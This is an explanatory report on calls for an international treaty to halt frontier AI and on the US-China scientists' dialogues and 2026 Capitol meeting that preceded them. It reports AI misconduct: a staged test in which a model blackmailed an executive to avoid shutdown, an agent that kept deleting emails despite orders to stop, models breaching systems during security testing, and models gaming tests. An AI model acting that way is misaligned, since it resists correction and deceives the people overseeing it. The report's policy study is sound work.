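# Calls for an Emergency Treaty to Halt Dangerous AI, and the US-China Academic Dialogue That Preceded Them

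## What is being asked for, and the ideas needed to follow it

Proposals for an emergency treaty on artificial intelligence ask governments to stop, by binding international agreement, the development of AI systems more capable than today's. They concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems existing or in development at a given time: the models underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude, not the narrow software that filters spam or plays chess. What worries supporters most is the possible end point, superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. (Legal drafts define the word in different ways, and the differences affect what a law would forbid.)

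David Krueger made the strongest version of the demand in September 2026. He is an assistant professor of AI at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He told a Canadian reporter that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". The remark appeared in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slowdown.

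"Immediate" means that governments would act before anyone can show exactly where the danger begins. "Indefinite" means that the stop has no expiry date, though Krueger leaves room for building AI later, once people have had time to decide how. Krueger argues in *Stop AI Now* that the stop must be "international" because if the United States stopped alone, the pause would last a few months, or a few years with luck, and then the race would resume. Mattila explains in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that enforcement would therefore fall to governments, above all those in Washington and Beijing.

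In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, Krueger said a halt would stop the training of bigger and more powerful systems, the manufacture of advanced AI chips and the construction of data centres. Some existing chips and chip factories would also go offline. Existing uses of AI, in medicine and translation for instance, are "not necessarily going anywhere". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commits more firmly to preserving access to current, safe applications. Taking chips offline conflicts a little with keeping existing services, because those services run on existing chips and would shrink if a government retired enough of them.

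### How a frontier model is made

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel; most are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and needs the cooling and power of a data centre, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. Very few firms can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain.

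Developers wire these chips together by the tens of thousands. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

The next stage is pre-training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The developer feeds it text, images and audio, and each time the model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training runs that process billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

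In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage takes less computing and more human labour. Finally, the developer adds other components, such as a chat window, a web browser or memory, and releases the product. Some developers also publish the model's weights, after which nobody can recall it.

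A treaty could regulate the early steps of this process far more easily than the late ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why regulating hardware is a good way for governments to control AI. Large clusters are detectable because they draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them, which is impossible with ideas. Inspectors can count chips, and the supply chain that produces them is concentrated. It also warns that detection would get harder if developers learned to spread one training run across many data centres.

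Later developments support that warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records advances in decentralised training and, a bigger problem for treaty drafters, a change in where progress comes from. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when answering a question, and less from model size. Capabilities also spread cheaply through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Controls on hardware would therefore most constrain the next giant training run and least constrain improvements to models that people already have.

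Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and building their successors, could widen that gap. If it speeds up the search for better training methods, the same number of chips will be enough to train more capable models, and a limit on chips will provide less safety than it did when negotiators wrote it.

### Training compute

Most treaty drafts limit a single quantity, training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The sum is simple:

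training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest figure it has for any training run. If 100,000 chips each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach that total in about 145 days.

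Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A ceiling set at today's level would, in two years, limit developers to about a twenty-fifth of the compute the trend implies. Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling, because they get more capability out of each operation. For that reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, proposed in TIME magazine in March 2023 that governments lower the ceiling over the years.

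Training compute is harder to count than the formula suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that there is no standard way to measure it, and that an explanatory recital in the European Union's AI Act suggests including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. In 2024, fine-tuning seldom used as much compute as pre-training, though the paper cites a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used about twice as much. Developers now rely more on post-training, so a treaty that counted only pre-training would leave a significant gap.

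### Loss of control

Most of these proposals respond to the danger of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that can undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, even if they could later recover it, but it reviews only systems that seek power and resist correction.

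Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. On evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, although their relevant skills were improving. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies and graded the case "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They looked at models released up to mid-2025. Democracy Now! reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each since admitted that one of their models broke into another organisation's systems during security testing, so both assessments describe weaker AI than is now in use.

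### Halt, ban, pacing and conditional treaty

Speakers often treat these four proposals as one. They would do quite different things.

A halt, or moratorium, stops the building of more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until the world meets stated conditions. For example, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction or geopolitical instability. They conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

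A ban permanently prohibits a class of system. Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, saying that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep improving less capable systems, so its effectiveness depends almost entirely on where the treaty sets the threshold and whether anyone can tell when a developer is about to cross it.

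Campaigners do not always use these terms as defined here. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition could be lifted once there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, so by the definitions here it is a halt applied to one class of system.

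Pacing means coordinating to slow frontier development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one such plan, published in July 2026, under which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep scaling up, but they would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of the year it might otherwise take.

Under a conditional treaty, governments agree on limits now and apply them only if an agreed danger sign appears. According to a TIME article on such a treaty, the political reason for making it conditional is that many people find an outright global pause unpalatable, since the missing pieces of human-level AI may still be a long way off. A conditional treaty would impose little burden if the sign never appeared. But it depends on someone noticing the sign in time, and the *International AI Safety Report*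 finds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected before release.

Discussions of all four also refer to red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that AI systems must never have or show. A red line can be the trigger in a conditional treaty or the thing that a ban forbids.

### Treaties, declarations and talks

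A treaty, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention, legally binds the states that consent to it, usually after they ratify it at home. A declaration records shared intentions but is not legally binding. The United States, China and more than two dozen other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not require them to act.

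A treaty normally binds only its parties, as Yudkowsky conceded to critics of the TIME essay. He answered that allied countries should be willing to destroy a non-signatory's unauthorised data centre by airstrike, a policy he said would be extraordinary. Governments that do sign will suspect each other of continuing the banned work in secret unless the treaty provides for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

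Only official talks, also called track one, in which participants represent their governments, can produce a treaty. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote ahead of an official US-China dialogue on AI planned for September 2026 that nobody should expect a treaty from it. In track-two dialogue, experts who do not represent their governments talk to one another, often with officials informed or present. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, is track two. The April 2026 meeting at the US Capitol fits that category less well because Senator Bernie Sanders hosted it in public, though the scientists who spoke had no authority to negotiate.

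### From the 2023 letters to December 2026

- March 2023: An open letter asks for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Scientists and public figures sign a statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: IDAIS begins.
- October 2025: The superintelligence letter appears; the Center for AI Safety soon counts over 50,000 signatories.
- April 2026: US and Chinese academics speak at the Capitol.
- June 2026: Miotti proposes a treaty ban.
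- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies, eventually 1,386 of them, ask Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing.
- September 2026: Amodei urges a slowdown, and other major developers back the call, as White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports. Krueger demands a moratorium.
- November 2026: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objects that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.
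- December 2026: No binding treaty to halt frontier AI exists.

The pause letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to spend the time on shared safety protocols. It asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs failed to act quickly. The May statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence that proposed no measures. It described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026).

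Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought its demands were too weak. In the same month, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, secured by immediate multinational agreements. In response to the May statement, the Future of Life Institute recommended international agreements modeled on the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and track-one diplomacy between the leading AI nations.

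Krueger's demand of September 2026 is close to one that Yudkowsky published three and a half years earlier. The Capitol meeting took place in April, before the sharpest calls of 2026 in September, but this does not show that it caused them. More immediate possible causes include the security-testing incidents and Amodei's essay, to which Krueger was replying.

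## Meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists, 2023 to 2025

The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, two weeks before governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It brought together computer scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Three more dialogues followed by July 2025, and each ended in a joint statement. The signatories asked for several things that a halt would need, such as a register of powerful models and methods for one state to check another's claims, but they never asked governments to stop building frontier AI.

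### How a track-two dialogue works

IDAIS, a track-two dialogue, had four conveners from outside government. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, teaches at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a small nonprofit, runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

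Private foundations fund the dialogues. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

A dialogue's source of funding can affect whether people listen to it. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers to avoid funders with a strong party allegiance or a known hawkish or dovish stance towards the participating countries. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, and the guide came out on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, so it is a fair indication of the organisers' aims.

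Guest and colleagues advise inviting mainly people with technical training who know the institutions they hope to influence, can look beyond official positions and want to solve the problem. They also favour inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two sides. But most other countries strong in AI research are US allies, which can make the meeting feel biased against China.

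The guide recommends the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Facilitators encourage technical discussion because technical questions more often have right answers. They can also send a deadlocked topic to a smaller working group, and they have to keep participants from saying too much. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that such talks could spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, or lead participants to reveal capabilities unintentionally.

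The participants then agree on a statement and present it to people with power. In Beijing the scientists settled their statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice they worked on the statement for the first half of the meeting, and policy experts, including former heads of state, joined them for the rest. Guest and colleagues give a strategic reason for publishing a joint statement. Each country may hold back on safety measures because it assumes the other will not reciprocate, and the statement is evidence that experts on both sides are worried.

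Governments can tolerate these meetings because they commit them to nothing. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a separate dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". For example, a Chinese professor might propose that both countries register large training runs. Chinese officials who disliked the idea could point out that the professor spoke in a personal capacity, and US officials who liked it could adopt it without having conceded anything to China. But this also means participants can't be sure how much official support a proposal has.

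### Ditchley Park and Beijing: drawing the red lines

The scientists met at Ditchley on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They released their statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full text in English and Chinese. Besides the four conveners, the 19 signatories included Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

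The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a set level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for "clear red lines", and if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their most advanced systems would stay within the lines. They would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Shutting down every copy is realistic only while a developer keeps the weights private, which may be why the signatories wanted registration to include open-source copies and derivatives.

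The English and Chinese versions differ in how certain they make the risk sound. In the English text, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text has no "may" and reads more like "will". Guest and colleagues had warned that some AI safety terms differ subtly in meaning between the two languages, and suggested that experts write shared glossaries.

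The Ditchley group did not specify where the red lines should lie. A larger group did so in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, when the Safe AI Forum's partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental laboratory that receives state money. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this time. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and several people from Chinese industry, among them Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines, which the signatories expected to add to:

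- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to copy itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not make anyone substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
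- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that do serious financial damage or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a developer could breach them by finishing a training run, before anyone had used the model. The power-seeking line forbids conduct, and its scope depends heavily on the word "unduly", which the signatories did not define. The replication line would permit automated AI research as long as people approved and assisted it, but a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

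To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above thresholds of compute or capability. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met common standards. Developers would carry the burden of proof. FAR.AI's account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement, though it quotes none of them.

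### Venice and Shanghai: enforcing them

The Safe AI Forum held the third meeting in Venice in September 2024, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, to work out how to stop anyone crossing the Beijing red lines. Signatories of the resulting statement included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI; and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three recommendations.

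Emergency preparedness agreements would commit each country's AI safety authority to model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires (danger signs agreed in advance) and contingency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures. The Venice signatories used "emergency" to mean a catastrophe that could come at any time, and they wanted governments to prepare for it. The campaigners calling for a treaty in 2026 want governments to act as though the emergency has begun.

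The safety assurance framework would require a developer to make a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, before deploying a model above a certain capability. Limited testing would be enough for models below an early-warning threshold. Above that threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it, and monitoring would continue after release.

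The signatories also wanted independent global research on safety and verification, with funding that would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research. Some of this research would develop ways to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about their systems, including declarations of large training runs. They suggested independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips.

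IDAIS met in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed again. New signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who would call for a pause on frontier training 16 months later, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, globally verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design.

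Most of this repeated what was said in Venice, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the description of the danger had changed. Earlier signatories had placed the risks largely in the future, while the Shanghai group wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, was one of the signatories.

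### How close the statements came to a halt

The Venice signatories came closest, because they wanted states to eventually set up an international regime that would prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This would ban a class of system. Their approval rule would also stop a particular training run if the developer could not make its safety case.

Russell had stated the principle at Ditchley, saying that developers who cannot show their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." If regulators applied this strictly, the result could look much like a halt, because the Venice signatories wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. But the signatories applied the rule only to models above a threshold, which they left for others to set, and did not propose a general stop.

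Between 2023 and 2025 the signatories' warnings became more urgent, but the measures they proposed became hardly any stricter. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, continued the pattern. Its statement appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, which is close to what the Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids. They proposed access controls and a legal compact under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release. Unlike the Ditchley group, they did not ask for the immediate shutdown of a system that crossed a red line.

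The need for consensus is probably part of the reason. Employees of Zhipu and Anthropic are unlikely to sign a text demanding that their own companies stop work.

### Older exchanges and the Pugwash precedent

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began discussing AI and national security before IDAIS started, and by July 2026 they had been doing so for seven years. Their central worry is that AI could draw the two countries into a conflict neither intends, which is a different problem from loss of control. The exchange has produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. His Brookings colleague Ryan Hass describes progress as jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve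 nothing followed by sudden advances.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported on another dialogue series, whose members met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI. ChinaTalk cites Concordia AI's count of 12 track-two (unofficial) dialogues between China and the West.

Guest and colleagues' main precedent was the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet-bloc and Western scientists met from 1957 to discuss controlling nuclear weapons. They cite the historians Kraft and Sachse, who write that Pugwash's founding idea, that scientists could set politics aside, was partly a myth, and that participants never gave up their national loyalties. Kraft and Sachse still credit the myth with fostering a sense of community, which perhaps preserved enough goodwill to keep the project going through periods of hostility. Guest and colleagues also cite research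 suggesting that international networks of experts helped bring about cooperation on nuclear arms control.

According to the historian Rubinson, Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. The Johnson administration avoided it for fear of political attack, and visa problems kept some scientists away.

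Several conditions today resemble those of the Soviet-American meetings. Two rival powers face a danger that could hurt both, and their scientists share a technical language. Chinese participants are also closer to their government than Western participants are to theirs, as Soviet participants were compared with the Americans.

Cold War governments owned the weapons that the scientists discussed. Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely a private-sector invention, so persuading officials is only part of the job. IDAIS partly makes up for this by inviting people from companies. No one at Pugwash had to argue that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious prospect. The Venice signatories were encouraged by the trusted verification methods that had made earlier agreements possible, but they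 were asking for new methods to be invented for AI.

### Influence on governments

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, made the most direct claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in forming policy, but he named no specific policy. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in both Beijing and Shanghai. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, but the official account omits which AI risks they discussed.

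Chinese leaders now use similar language. At the 2026 World AI Forum, President Xi Jinping spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists this remark among others. But MIRI traces China's willingness to engage on AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the Ditchley meeting, and Chinese officials could have learned the phrase from many other sources.

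The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work offers firmer evidence of the meetings' influence. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception and cyberattack, among other dangers, and an accompanying report tested 18 models against them. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which also used the concepts of red lines and early-warning indicators. However, the framework is guidance for developers, not law, and companies elsewhere already had similar frameworks.

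The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions, as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risk, and as proof that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. This supports the case for dialogue, though not for IDAIS in particular, and Carnegie's president had signed the Venice statement.

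The organisers' guide recommends inviting people who already want to solve the problem, so agreement among participants is poor evidence of what AI scientists in general believe. The meetings were never meant as a survey, but they show that some senior people in both countries can agree on specific measures. That is useful to an official who assumes that the other side does not care.

The Chinese participants' universities and laboratories answer to the state more than American ones do, and Guest and colleagues accept that this may limit what the participants can say. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, noted that some of the Chinese institutions represented at Venice are state-funded and advise the government. However, those connections are an advantage for a dialogue that hopes to influence Beijing. Fu Ying can speak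 to audiences that a Canadian professor cannot, and Concordia AI reports that she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A signature like hers is weak evidence of Chinese policy, though it is better evidence that Beijing does not mind the subject being raised.

The statements are also not binding, and the record of voluntary promises is discouraging. Companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. Edelman answers that track two exists to supply ideas that governments can use or ignore, because officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues. That defence is reasonable if the ideas reach policymakers, but China Focus, which is sympathetic to this kind of cooperation,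 asks why the research so rarely does.

Guest and colleagues report that dialogue can also backfire, because people who hear about catastrophic risk sometimes respond by wanting their own side to build powerful AI faster. For that reason, they advise facilitators to keep military uses largely off the agenda.

Access to government officials has also been lopsided. IDAIS describes sessions with senior Chinese officials at two of the four meetings but mentions none with serving American officials, though a treaty would need the consent of both governments.

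## The April 2026 meeting of US and Chinese academics at the US Capitol

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, questioned four academics about the dangers of AI at a public meeting in the US Capitol. Two of the four were Chinese, and the meeting let them address a serving American politician, which the IDAIS scientists apparently never did. All four speakers thought that people could lose control of advanced AI, but only David Krueger told governments outright to stop. The Chinese speakers mainly asked for cooperation on safety.

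### Format and speakers

The Chinese speakers joined online at 7 a.m. Beijing time on 30 April, so Chinese accounts give the later date. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and the organisers streamed it live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

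Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the only speaker from an American university, since Krueger works in Montreal. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and signed the first IDAIS statement. Xue Lan studies science and technology policy at Tsinghua University and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance that includes Zeng.

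Sanders had picked only panelists who already shared his concern about AI risk. He introduced Krueger as the initiator of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the statement against superintelligence.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains the full transcript. In his opening remarks, Sanders complained that countries had not agreed on a treaty to regulate AI, as they had with nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

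### What the speakers feared

Sanders first asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark thought the chance of civilisation ending was probably much higher than 20 per cent if companies carried on without regulation. He said that if companies built superintelligence, machines could run the economy without people, and that things usually end badly for groups that have no influence and that nobody needs.

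He also described an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. The model searched the company's email, found that the chief executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it unless he called off the shutdown. Nobody had suggested blackmail. Because the test was staged, it is evidence that a model can come up with such a plan, but little evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

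Krueger explained how control might fail. Companies are building agents, AI systems that act for long periods without supervision. Developers hope to give agents the goals they intend, which researchers call alignment, but they have no reliable way to do this or to tell whether they have succeeded. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not pursue that goal afterwards. Krueger gave a minor example in which a researcher at Meta asked an agent to clean up an inbox, and it kept deleting emails despite repeated orders to stop.

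Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if governments do nothing. He guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took 20. His main reason was that the leading companies already used AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate the research as well.

Tegmark agreed that scientists understand very little about how these systems work. His group had worked on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. He had decided to leave the field because developers were much closer to building something uncontrollable than to understanding it.

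Zeng also worried about existing AI systems. He said users wrongly believe that these systems understand them or have feelings, and that this misunderstanding could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. People lose control most easily when they hand decisions to AI, or when it works too fast for them to notice they should step in. His institute sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart to each in human society, so he called AI a mirror that reflects the bad behaviour in its training data.

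Zeng then argued that a provably 100 per cent safe AI may be impossible, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematics. This overstates their results, which rule out a general method for settling every such question about every program. Engineers can still prove particular properties of particular programs. But Zeng's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He wanted developers to make AI as safe as they can before they "move up" to something more powerful.

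Zeng and Krueger openly disagreed about what superintelligence would do. Krueger pointed to the species humans have driven extinct and thought people would probably suffer the same fate. Zeng answered that people could teach AI to be "super altruistic" by learning to treat other animals better, and that humans and AI might then live together. Tegmark preferred not to rely on AI being kind. He wanted companies to build narrow, controllable AI, for example to cure cancer, and to leave people in charge.

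These views support different treaties. If Zeng is right, governments would want a prohibition they can lift once scientists know how to build an altruistic superintelligence. Tegmark's argument that people should remain in charge is closer to supporting a permanent ban.

### Xue Lan's account of Chinese regulation

Xue said that international efforts on AI risk, such as the AI summits and the United Nations' scientific panel, were fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, rule-making that lags behind the technology, and geopolitical tension between the main AI countries.

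Sanders then asked what China was doing. Xue described its approach as "agile" and "adaptive". By agile, he meant that regulators act quickly, accept that their rules will have gaps, and fix them later. Officials and companies try to identify risks together instead of trying to outwit each other. Regulators also avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless the public is in clear danger, according to the written version of his answers. That version appears in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads.

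He used "adaptive" to mean that China builds up its rules in layers. It began with general principles, added laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and then regulated particular technologies, as in its temporary measures on generative AI. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which they updated at a Shanghai conference in 2025. Zeng mentioned newer rules from ten ministries that restrict how closely human-like chatbots may interact with children.

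Xue admitted that the system had weaknesses. For anyone who wants a halt, the most important is that none of the laws he named limits how capable a model may become. The voluntary commitments come closest to addressing frontier AI, but AI Frontiers had found that none of the Chinese companies that made such promises in Seoul in 2024 had kept them. A preference for nudges would also fit poorly with a treaty that forbids certain training runs, though Xue's exception for clear danger would allow for such a treaty.

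### Safe zones

Xue accepted that the United States and China are rivals. He proposed that they look for "safe zones", subjects on which both would gain from working together while they compete on others. He thought AI safety was one, because if one country is not safe, no country is. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system that could copy itself across the internet, American computers would be exposed too. American officials therefore have a selfish reason to want Chinese laboratories to know how to prevent such a loss of control.

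At the meeting, Xue suggested joint work on safety standards, technology and protocols. The institute's written version specifies "protocols for emergencies". Its news report, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), goes further, listing mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared systems for monitoring risk. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept safety work done to the other's standards. Shared monitoring would be the most useful for a treaty, because governments could build on it to check compliance. But in the transcript Xue mentions neither mutual recognition nor shared monitoring.

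The institute's version also includes a question that is missing from Pekingnology's transcript, in which Sanders asks Xue about a lecture where Xue had called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue gives much the same answer in both texts. He had probably received the questions in advance and prepared his replies, in which case he had thought about how much to ask for.

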